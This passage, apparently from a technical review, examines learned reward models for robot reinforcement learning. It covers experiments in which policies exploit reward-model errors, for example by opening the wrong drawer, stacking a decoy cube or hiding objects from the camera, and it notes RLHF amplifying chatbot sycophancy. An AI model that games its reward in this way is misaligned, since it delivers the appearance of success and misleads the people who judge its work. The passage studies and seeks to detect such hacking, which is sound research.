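These comparisons can therefore show which of two rewards worked better in a particular set-up, if the team kept everything else the same. They can't be used to rank reward models from different papers. For example, Robo-Dopamine's 95% and Robometer's 85% don't show that Robo-Dopamine is the better reward model, because the two figures come from different tasks, algorithms and starting policies.

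Nie and colleagues controlled more of the setup than most comparisons do. On six real-world tasks, they froze each reward model, used the same starting procedure and learning settings within a task, and stopped training after 30 minutes. They gave both reward models, Robometer and their own Event2Reward, five good and five flawed recordings of each task beforehand. On three precise insertion tasks, policies trained with Event2Reward averaged 60.0%, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On three other manipulation tasks, where π0 supplied the starting policy, the averages were 90.0% for Event2Reward and 81.7% for Robometer. The choice of reward may matter less when the starting policy can already perform most of the movements, though Robometer's higher score on these tasks also left less room for improvement.

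The 30 minutes included the time spent computing rewards, so a faster model allowed more practice. This is sensible for someone choosing a system to use, but it means the scores depend on speed as well as the quality of the predictions. In most of these papers, developers also compare their own new reward model with its competitors, and they presumably know best how to tune their own.

### RECAP: the same prediction, used to sort actions

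RECAP, the training recipe behind the policy π*0.6, also predicts the time remaining. Amin and colleagues use the prediction to decide which recorded actions were better than usual, but never reward the robot for reducing that time.

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step before the end costs 1. A success adds nothing further, while a failure adds a large penalty. The sum of these numbers from any frame to the end of the attempt is that frame's return.
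2. A network learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. Its output is a distribution over 201 bins, and the mean is the value V.
3. Each recorded action gets an advantage, which compares what happened over the next N steps with what the network expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

4. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the action gets the label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative".
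5. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the label as part of its text input. When it controls the robot, the label is always set to positive.

Without failures, V is −d, and the advantage over N steps before the goal becomes

$$A_t = \big[d(o_t) - d(o_{t+N})\big] - N.$$

RECAP's advantage over a series of steps is the total undiscounted steps-to-go reward minus the number of steps taken. Suppose the predicted number of steps remaining falls from 40 to 35 in ten steps. The steps-to-go reward is +5, although the robot moved at half the usual pace. The advantage is 5 − 10 = −5, so RECAP labels the action as negative. If the prediction had fallen to 25, the advantage would have been +5. The advantage is positive only when the robot progresses faster than the average of the recorded behaviour, whereas the steps-to-go reward is positive for any progress.

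For the next round, the team adds the new attempts to the data and retrains both networks from their original pretrained checkpoints, which in the team's experience prevents drift. The value function therefore learns from the policy's latest mistakes, whereas the steps-to-go recipe keeps its reward model frozen.

People have to judge the outcome of every attempt and reset the scene. In some experiments, an expert also watches the robot and takes over by remote control when it gets into trouble. RECAP labels these corrections as positive whatever the value function predicts. This helps with mistakes that the robot wouldn't recover from on its own, but it assumes that the expert's actions were good.

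Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. Each task takes 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about six seconds for a typical push in LanguageTable. Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

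The T-shirt experiment is closest to the steps-to-go loop because the experts made no corrections. Four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by 50% over both rounds. In the box experiment, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell in the first round and doubled in the second, so stopping after one round would have made the method look worse than it was.

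In another test, the team laid out a T-shirt so that the starting policy usually folded it with the collar in the wrong place. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

### Why sorting puts less pressure on prediction errors

A policy trained directly on predicted reward keeps changing as long as some other behaviour earns more. If d is far too low when the gripper hides a badly placed peg, the robot gets a large reward for hiding it. A larger error produces a larger update, and the updated policy hides the peg more often, which reinforces the behaviour further.

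Sorting limits both effects. The label records only whether an action passed the threshold, so an action that the model overrates by 50 steps gets the same label as one that truly saved two. There is also a limit on how much more common an action can become. If the policy fits the labelled data exactly, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a, o)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}.$$

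The numerator of the fraction is at most 1, so if 40% of the recorded actions in a situation have a positive label, no action can become more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common in one round. A robot that hid the peg in 1% of cases would hide it in at most 2.5% of cases after that round, however large the error.

The limit applies to each round separately. With the same error and the same 40%, the share could grow to 6% after two rounds and 16% after three. But RECAP retrains its value function between rounds, so each failed attempt in which the peg was hidden lowers the prediction for that view. This correction depends on humans labeling the outcomes. If the model's own success detector labeled attempts with a hidden peg as successes, retraining would reinforce the mistake.

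Exaggerating the difference between the policy's behaviour with and without the positive label can push the policy further towards positively labelled actions. Amin and colleagues warn that strong settings can drive actions to the extremes of the recorded range and make the robot move aggressively, and they preferred to adjust the threshold.

This restraint also limits the policy, which can mostly only learn to use actions already in the data more often. New solutions have to come from random variation in the robot's behaviour or from a person's corrections. A robot that optimises the reward directly can, in principle, keep moving further from its initial behaviour.

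The evidence that sorting works better in practice is weaker than the argument for it. Amin and colleagues took the data they had used to train their final T-shirt policy and tried two other algorithms on it, PPO, which optimises the advantages more directly, and AWR, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high advantages. Both did far worse than RECAP and struggled to improve on the starting policy. But PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, and here it had to learn from old recordings, with very small updates to keep training stable. AWR also sorts data, so sorting alone can't explain RECAP's lead. They also didn't measure whether any of the policies exploited errors in the value function.

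Sorting attempts by progress score can still go badly wrong if the scores are poor. In a real-robot experiment, Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts on each of four tasks and scored them with two progress models. They duplicated the attempts with high scores, truncated those with middling scores shortly after their best moment, and discarded the rest. They then trained policies to imitate the remaining data and tested each policy 60 times.

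| Task | Starting policy | Scores from an untuned model | Scores from the team's progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

With the untuned model, Qwen3-VL, success on the drawer task fell from 47% to 18%, even though no policy optimised the model's scores directly. On the tissue task, the same model gave the best result. The experiments didn't include a policy cloned from all 60 attempts without scores, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 8% to 95% came from choosing good attempts and how much from training on more attempts.

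## Experiments that look for reward hacking

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp an object by comparing pairs of video clips. The hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and OpenAI added thick lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, later measured over-optimisation in language models, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. As they trained harder against a smaller learned reward model, the score from the large model rose and then fell.

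Few robotics experiments measure reward hacking. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of models that judge robot attempts, calls the question of how far a policy can safely be optimised against such a model "largely undeveloped". The survey adds that claims of robustness come from each reward model's own developers. Experiments that look for hacking need a measure of success independent of the reward model. This is easy to get in simulation because the simulator records where every object is.

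### Opening the wrong drawer

In Luo and colleagues' *CriticHack*, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator's joint positions determine the outcome, while the reward model receives only eight camera images and the instruction.

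The starting policy was a diffusion policy, which, like π0, turns random noise into movements. It had learned from demonstrations and never trained on a learned reward. The team fine-tuned it with PPO for 5,040 attempts, using a frozen Robometer to supply one reward at the end of each attempt. As a control, they ran the same training with a ground-truth reward based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. They tested each policy on the same 512 random seeds. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of these tests and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

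| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three learned rewards made the robot better at the task and also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. With the ground-truth reward, the change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. The increase appeared in all five Robometer runs and in three more on another machine. Over eight runs with each reward, a gap this consistent would arise by chance about one time in 5,000. The Robometer policies ended at nearly the same statistical distance from the starting policy as those trained with the ground-truth reward.

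These failure rates exclude attempts in which the robot opened both drawers. With those included, the share of all attempts in which it opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the ground-truth reward.

The team repeated the comparison on a second cabinet layout, with a starting policy that had already trained on scores from both reward models. This time the control was a true progress-difference reward, which at every decision equaled the increase in the middle drawer's opening as a fraction of 54 mm. With this control, success rose by 13.3 points and wrong-object failures didn't increase. With Robometer, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Rewarding changes in progress therefore doesn't cause this failure if progress is measured correctly.

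Luo and colleagues also ran policies from the first layout on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials for the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after ground-truth training. The 14-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so it's fairly certain that the failure rate is higher with Robometer, but not how much higher. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, which could be chance. The trials show that a habit of going for the wrong object, learned in simulation, carries over to hardware, but all the training was simulated, so it's still unknown what would happen if the robot practised on real images.

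### Why the usual checks pass

Anyone adopting a reward model would probably check whether it scores successes above failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passes both checks here.

A common measure of the ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives .5. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850, which looks good. But it was only .539 for successes against wrong-object failures, and .914 for successes against all other failures. The overall figure is a weighted average of these two, and only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer:

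$$\tfrac{72}{424}\times .539 + \tfrac{352}{424}\times .914 = .850.$$

The overall AUROC would still have been .76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, so it mostly measures the easier task of distinguishing a success from an attempt that made no progress.

The success rate rises because training mostly replaces attempts that accomplished nothing. On the second layout, the team compared each test attempt before and after training with Robometer. Over five runs, 189 failures of other kinds became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Someone tracking only the success rate would see steady improvement and have little reason to watch the videos.

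### Which behaviours become more common

Luo and colleagues explain these results with a standard formula. Suppose that training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here τ is a whole attempt, r(τ) is its total reward, and the KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different attempts have changed. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each π(τ) to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. This gives

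$$r(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} = \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The result is called an exponential tilt. It makes each attempt more or less common according to its score alone. Summing over all the attempts with a given outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, gives the outcome's new share:

$$p(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

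If optimisation is weak, r/β is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to 1 + r/β. The share then becomes

$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean score and $\bar r$ is the mean over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition to explain why training on human preferences can make chatbots agree more often with users' false beliefs.

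On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's mean score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 overall, which implies about .18 for the other failures. Successes are .32 above the overall mean and wrong-object failures are .29 above it, so they should grow at nearly the same rate. With β = 1, the approximation gives:

- successes: 17.2% × 1.32 = 22.7%
- wrong-object failures: 14.1% × 1.29 = 18.2%
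- other failures: 68.7% × 0.86 = 59.1%

If the reward were 1 for success and 0 for anything else, the overall mean would be 0.172. Wrong-object failures would score below that mean, so their share would fall from 14.1% to 11.7% (14.1% × 0.828).

To compare the full formula with real training, the team chose β so that the predicted rise in reward matched the rise that training achieved. The formula then predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Real training produced average increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. The formula correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures, probably because it can only reweight what the starting policy already does, while real training also changes the robot's movements.

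Changing the reward also changed the result, as the rule predicts. On the second layout, the team used a success classifier trained on simulator labels as the reward. The classifier gave wrong-object failures a mean score of .05, compared with .12 overall. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures didn't increase.

### When success itself falls

Success kept rising in the main drawer results, so they don't show over-optimisation as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it. But the same formula predicts the classic decline in success if optimisation is strong enough, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest scores.

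The next table illustrates this with an invented example that uses the drawer study's starting shares and mean scores. Every success scores .64 and every other failure .18. Half of the wrong-object failures score .90 and the other half .32, which keeps their mean at .61.

| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
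| 1 | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| 5 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| 10 | 15% | 84% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The success rate doubles and then collapses, even though successful attempts have a higher mean score than failed ones throughout. Robometer's real scores on the second layout had a similar problem, with wrong-object failures making up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts out of about 21,000.

Luo and colleagues produced reward hacking by training a much simpler policy. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, so training could concentrate on the few sequences with the highest scores. In one drawer run with GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts within small groups, the mean Robometer score rose from .30 to .79, but successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same selector succeeded 54 times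 when trained on true completion, so the 24 sequences did include good ones.

Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the team's 20 selector experiments, which covered two tasks, two learned rewards and two training algorithms. The increase appeared in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, which scores how well an image matches an instruction. But LIV also wasn't a useful reward on the drawer task, since success didn't clearly improve in any of those six runs.

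### A prediction on a stacking task

Some failures take the place of only certain kinds of attempt, so the overall mean is the wrong score to compare them with. In the second *CriticHack* task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lies nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A wrong stack therefore took the place of a correct one, and the relevant comparison is between their scores.

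When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the correct cube, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. When the decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged .67 and correct stacks .55. Before training, the team predicted that wrong stacks would become more common. Over three runs, they rose from 20% to 69%, whereas training with a reward for true success eliminated them.

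When the team swapped the two cubes, the same preference for a position favoured the correct cube. They predicted that wrong stacks wouldn't increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero while success rose above 80%. They also correctly predicted no increase if half of the training used a blue decoy. Robometer scored blue stacks low, and the policy chose the same position with either decoy.

These are good tests of the rule because the predictions were made before the results were known and were not all the same. Applying the rule correctly means working out which attempts a failure replaces, which requires some knowledge of how the starting policy behaves as well as the scores. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks averaged about .52 and all attempts .34, so comparing wrong stacks with the overall mean would have predicted an increase that didn't happen.

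### Checking a reward before training

The rule leads to a check that needs no training:

1. Run the starting policy.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

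In the *CriticHack* studies, this check took between 120 and 512 attempts, a small fraction of the 5,040 in one training run. On a real robot, a person could label the videos. In the starting policy's 120 hardware trials, Robometer's mean score was .59 for wrong-object failures, compared with .10 overall, so the check gives a warning on real images too.

The check was right in all nine studies in which the team fine-tuned the whole diffusion policy, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. That is a strong record for a test that needs so few resources. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and eight of them use some form of Robometer, so it's unclear how well the check would work for a different kind of reward or failure.

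The check also works only if somebody thinks of the failure in advance and the starting policy already shows it. In the formula, an outcome with a starting share of zero stays at zero, but real training can produce new behaviour. A robot might learn to block the camera only after thousands of attempts. The check would miss this, which is a good reason to keep inspecting attempts during training.

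*No Free Checker* suggests scoring each checkpoint with a separate panel of reward models. A panel would help if the models made different mistakes. On the drawer task, though, Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores to the wrong drawer, so a panel of those two would probably have approved the policies.

Stopping training early would not have helped much either, because it would have meant less improvement as well as fewer wrong-object failures. On the second layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points.

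### Putting the other objects back

By this explanation, a wrong-object failure gets its high score by moving something that the instruction doesn't name, so Luo and colleagues tried removing that movement from the images. After each attempt, their software restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns every unnamed object to its starting position, and renders the images again. The same frozen Robometer then scores the new images. For example, if the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, Robometer receives images in which neither drawer has moved.

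On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27. The mean score of successes barely changed, from .64 to .61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and none occurred during training.

| Task and measure | Starting policy | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the re-rendered reward |
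|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drawer, success | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Simulated drawer, wrong object | 14% | 25% | 16% |
| Stacking, wrong object | 20% | 69% | 0% |
| Real drawer, success | 11% | 18% | 18% |
| Real drawer, wrong object | 8% | 24% | 11% |

In simulation, the re-rendered reward used no outcome labels but worked as well as the ground-truth reward on the drawer task. On the stacking task, it raised success from 19% to 82%.

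A control experiment supports the explanation. Rendering the images again without moving anything back still led to more wrong-object failures on both tasks, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which withheld the reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, hurt performance on the drawer task. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer. After training on this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

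The repair depends heavily on a simulator. It requires a complete record of the scene that software can edit and render again, as well as a list of the objects that the instruction names. A real robot can use a policy trained this way, but it can't compute the reward from its own camera images while practising. The method would also fail on tasks that require moving an object the instruction doesn't name. If a box blocks the drawer and the robot moves it aside, the re-rendered images show the box back in the way.

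### How far this carries over to steps-to-go

None of the rewards in *CriticHack* predicts steps-to-go. The main runs used only Robometer's success probability at the last frame, not its progress output. RoboReward graded the finished attempt, and LIV measured the similarity between image and text. Only Robometer's published recipe used a progress predictor, and it combined the level of progress, not the change in progress, with a faulty success detector.

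The tilt rule applies to any total reward. Without discounting, the steps-to-go reward for an attempt adds up to the first d minus the last. Suppose every drawer attempt starts at d = 40, with successes ending at 0 and ordinary failures at 35. Wrong-object failures end at 20, because the network does not reliably identify which drawer the instruction means. The total rewards are then 40 for successes, 5 for ordinary failures and 20 for wrong-object failures. With the starting shares from *CriticHack*, the mean total reward is about 13, so wrong-object failures are above it and become more common at first, even though they earn only half the reward of a success.

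In this example, further optimisation would make wrong-object failures less common once the policy had improved enough for its average reward to pass 20. A team that stops training at a plateau might not reach that point. If the network gave the same d after either drawer opened, further optimisation would never correct the problem.

As with success detection, whether a steps-to-go network gives credit for the wrong object depends on how much the named object varies in its demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues don't compare how often the robot pushed the wrong block before and after practice. Such failures might also contribute to the decline they saw after the peak, but there is no evidence for this yet.

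Reward hacking could have caused a smaller share of attempts to fail in their experiments than in the drawer task, because policies that succeeded in 87–88% of real attempts failed in at most 13% for any reason. It is a greater concern early in training, on harder tasks, and for instructions that were rare in the demonstrations.

### Training from scratch on a model's judgement

The *CriticHack* policies could already do some of the task. A policy that starts from random movements visits far more unusual situations, so it has more chances to find an error in the reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from random movements on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a real table. The policies had no demonstrations or success labels, and their only reward was the progress that a vision-language model predicted from video.

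SOLE-R1, the team's own reward model, has 8 billion parameters. At each time step, it writes a short description of what has changed and then outputs a progress score between −100 and 100. Its training data included videos of failed and partly failed attempts, which the team made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations and by playing parts of real ones backwards. The team used the score, clipped and rescaled, as the reward. They also tried potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the score, but found the plain score sufficient.

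Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks with SOLE-R1, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. With the specialised models that don't write out their reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, policies had almost no success outside Meta-World, one of the simulators.

A low success rate can result from reward hacking or from a reward that is too weak to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing the highest progress the model predicted during an episode with the highest true reward the policy earned. High predicted progress with low true reward indicates hacking. If both are low, the model correctly predicted little progress, but its reward gave the robot too little guidance. Failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were mostly due to hacking, while those with SOLE-R1 were mostly due to weak guidance.

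The team also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each one a main error.

| Main error of the reward model | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the task successful against the visible evidence | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Gave credit because the scene resembled the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Object's state was unclear from the camera view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Missed a brief event, such as contact | 34% | 14% | 17% |
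| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The general models sometimes treated an object hidden from view as lifted, or a gripper near an object as holding it. During training, the robot then learned to produce those scenes.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated nut-assembly task. The reward predicted by a vision-language model kept rising during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model gave many positive rewards before the nut was in place, and the policy learned to collect them.

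These results are good evidence that a policy can exploit a general model's mistakes when nothing else guides it, but weaker evidence of how much better SOLE-R1 is. The highest prediction in an episode can come from a single bad frame, so this measure makes a noisy model look easier to exploit. The reward formula also rewarded the level of progress, which encourages lingering, so a different formula might have led to fewer failures with every model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also no longer the strongest general models.

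### Three causes of hacking

The experiments suggest three main reasons a policy can exploit a reward model. The model may interpret the instruction incorrectly, the policy may reach a state unlike the model's training data, or the camera may not show what is needed to judge progress. It helps to identify the cause because a remedy for one may not fix another.

The drawer result comes from misreading the instruction. Luo and colleagues tested this by rescoring 3,584 recorded attempts with the same images but different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so it does use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which one. RoboReward made the same mistake, with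 average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

This happened even though Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had trained Robometer on mismatched instructions. They paired videos of different tasks and set the progress label to zero when the instruction didn't fit. Most of these pairs were probably too easy, since a model can tell a video of stirring a pot from one of opening a drawer without learning what "middle" means. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene. Similarly, Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that models that judge whether a task succeeded can reject a wrong object only if their training included such failures or they correctly connect the instruction to the objects.

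Unfamiliar states can also lead to reward hacking, even when the instruction is clear. Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1 without the realistic failed attempts, keeping only good demonstrations and artificially reversed videos. Hacking increased substantially. Policies learned to hover near the target object or line up with it, and the model scored this as progress. The team kept the rest of the training the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that leaving out the failures caused the increase. It also supports the earlier concern that reversed videos are a poor substitute for real mistakes. A steps-to-go model trained only on successes carries the same risk.

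When the camera's view is blocked, even a person or model that interprets the images perfectly could be wrong about the result. The simulated hand from 2017 fooled human judges this way, even though they knew what grasping looks like. In the *SOLE-R1* experiments, policies got credit for lifting an object by hiding it from the camera. More failure data would help only if the model learned to give low scores when the result is hidden. SOLE-R1 tends to do this, which protects against hacking, but a robot may then get no reward for real progress that the camera misses.

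Lee and colleagues describe an attempt that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the top grade, even though the robot ended up holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down. The camera angle may have made the height hard to judge, or the model may have seen too few near misses in training. Scoring the same moment from another camera would help separate these explanations. If the grade dropped, the original view was probably the problem, but if it stayed high from a camera that clearly showed the gap, the problem would be the model.

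## Experiments that try to repair the reward

Re-rendering the scene kept the drawer robot from learning to open the wrong drawer, but this method needs a simulator that can put every object back. Most other repairs work from camera images. Some add failures to the reward model's training data, some limit how much the model's predictions affect the robot's training, and some divide the task into stages.

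Teams can test a repair by checking whether the repaired model scores recorded videos more accurately, or by training policies with and without the repair. Comparing policies is the stronger test because, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey, an accurate progress estimator may still be unsuitable for closed-loop control.

### Reversed videos as artificial failures

Demonstrations rarely contain failures, so *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes artificial ones by playing parts of successful videos backwards. It cuts a video of T frames at a random frame i and appends the frames before i in reverse order. The t-th reversed frame gets the progress label (i − t)/T. For example, if a 40-frame video of a robot picking up a cup is cut at frame 30 and then runs back ten frames, the label rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.5.

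When a training video is rewound, each reversed frame keeps the label it had in the forward video. A model that takes a single image as input therefore learns nothing new, because it gets the same images with the same labels. Rewinding helps models that take a longer history as input, since these could otherwise learn that progress always rises with time. It would probably do little for the LanguageTable steps-to-go model, which receives only the current and previous frames.

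A real drop also looks different from a lift played backwards, which lowers the cup gently to where it stood with the gripper still around it. When a robot drops a cup, the gripper stays in the air while the cup falls, tips over and may roll out of view. No rewound demonstration contains those images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound clips are physically implausible, but argue that this is harmless because the model won't be given such clips in use. The bigger problem is that rewinding can't produce some real failures. Tian and colleagues raise this objection, and it fits the *SOLE-R1* result that hacking increased when training relied on reversed videos without realistic failures.

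Rewinding helped on recorded rollouts. The team collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts on 17 simulated tasks that were new to the reward model. The rank correlation between the predicted and true order of these three groups was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. Swapping two neighbouring groups gives a correlation of 0.5, so the model without rewinding did only slightly better than one that makes this mistake on every task.

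Another variant shows why successful videos are a poor test. When the network received each frame's position, its predictions matched the frame order in successful videos better (0.85 instead of 0.79), but it ranked the three groups worse (0.71 instead of 0.82).

Policies also learned well from the full ReWiND reward. On eight new simulated tasks, they reached a typical success rate of 79%, about twice that of the best competing reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. But a person signalled each success, which earned a bonus and ended the attempt. Zhang, Luo and colleagues decided against detecting success with a fixed threshold because the range of predicted progress varies between new tasks. These experiments also didn't test ReWiND without rewinding, so they don't show how much rewinding contributed.

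### Labels for retries

Human demonstrations do contain some real mistakes, usually followed by a correction. ReTVL, the method in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, uses these. Annotators mark the moment at which the operator starts to correct a mistake, and the model learns that its value V should be lower near that moment than shortly before or after. For a pair of short video histories, h⁺ further from the mark and h⁻ closer to it, the loss is

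$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+) - V(h^-)}{T}\right).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, T controls how sharply the loss penalises a wrong order, and the weight w shrinks as h⁺ gets further from the mark. Ordinary progress labels still apply outside these stretches.

The test used four real tasks, with 30 annotated recordings per task for training and 20 for evaluation. One score measured how reliably a model assigned higher values to the moments before a mistake than to the moment of the retry. ReTVL scored 0.74. A model with the same architecture that learned the time remaining until success, much as d does, scored 0.30. Robometer scored 0.09, despite having the highest VOC, 0.994. Unlike the other two, it was not trained on these tasks. Adding dips to the progress labels gave 0.49, so comparing pairs worked better than prescribing the size of each dip.

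The team then used changes in V to weight the actions in a larger set of flawed demonstrations, and cloned policies from them. Average success was 41% with equal weights, 63% with weights from the time-remaining model and 80% with ReTVL. With 80 trials per method, the gap between 63% and 80% is probably not due to chance. But weighted cloning, like RECAP's sorting, limits how far a policy can exploit errors in V, and the team has not tried ReTVL in online reinforcement learning. The loss also treats every correction as a success, so if an operator's second attempt fails too, the model still learns that the situation has improved.

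### Simulated failures

A simulator can produce failures that no demonstrator recorded. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) divided each manipulation into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and disturbed the robot at chosen points. They switched off collision avoidance to cause collisions, shifted the grasp target to cause misses, and rotated the gripper during transport until the object fell. They also simulated jittery movement and recovery from collisions. In a failed attempt, the progress label rises until the failure and then decays. Automatic checks discard attempts that did not go as planned, such as an intended miss in which the gripper caught the object.

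The training data combine about 12,500 of these attempts with 14,000 from other sources. Removing the failures raised the average error on the team's own held-out simulated recordings from 0.081 to 0.131, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is unsurprising, because the test recordings contain failures too. With the failures included, the error on real-robot recordings was 0.259, which is about half that of the competing models but too large to distinguish a task that is three quarters done from a finished one.

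Fang and colleagues also trained policies with the reward, always alongside a true success signal. In simulation, they scaled the predicted progress so that its sum over an episode can't exceed the reward for success. This means that, without discounting, a robot that lingers near the goal can't earn more than one that finishes. They describe the success rates as competitive with or better than those from the success signal alone.

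On a real arm, adding the reward raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. With ten trials per policy, two equally good policies could easily differ by this much by chance. Training lasted only about 20 attempts for the cups and 10 for the ball, so the policies had little chance to find a fault in the reward. None of these policies trained with a version of the model without simulated failures.

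### Showing a model real failures

Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of real failures improve the reward without retraining. They added the examples to the prompt of GVL with GPT-5 and repeated their comparison with human rankings.

Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of those failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where the mistakes are easy to see. Videos weren't enough for pouring and tool use, but also including a reward for every moment of a failed attempt in the prompt improved accuracy by about 10%. To get these rewards, the team sampled ten sets of predictions from GVL and kept one whose ranking agreed with the human evaluator.

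The difference between text and video suggests that the model had a general concept of failure but couldn't recognise failures on video. The size of the gains is less certain because the examples came from the same tasks as the test. To use the method on a new task, someone would first have to collect failures on that task. The experiment also used only recorded attempts, so it didn't test whether a policy might learn to avoid the failures in the prompt and find others.

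Tian and colleagues discuss having the model estimate its own uncertainty instead of collecting failures. They object that measuring how often a model mistakes a failure for a success requires more than successful data. Several teams have nevertheless tried to make rewards more conservative during training without labelled failures.

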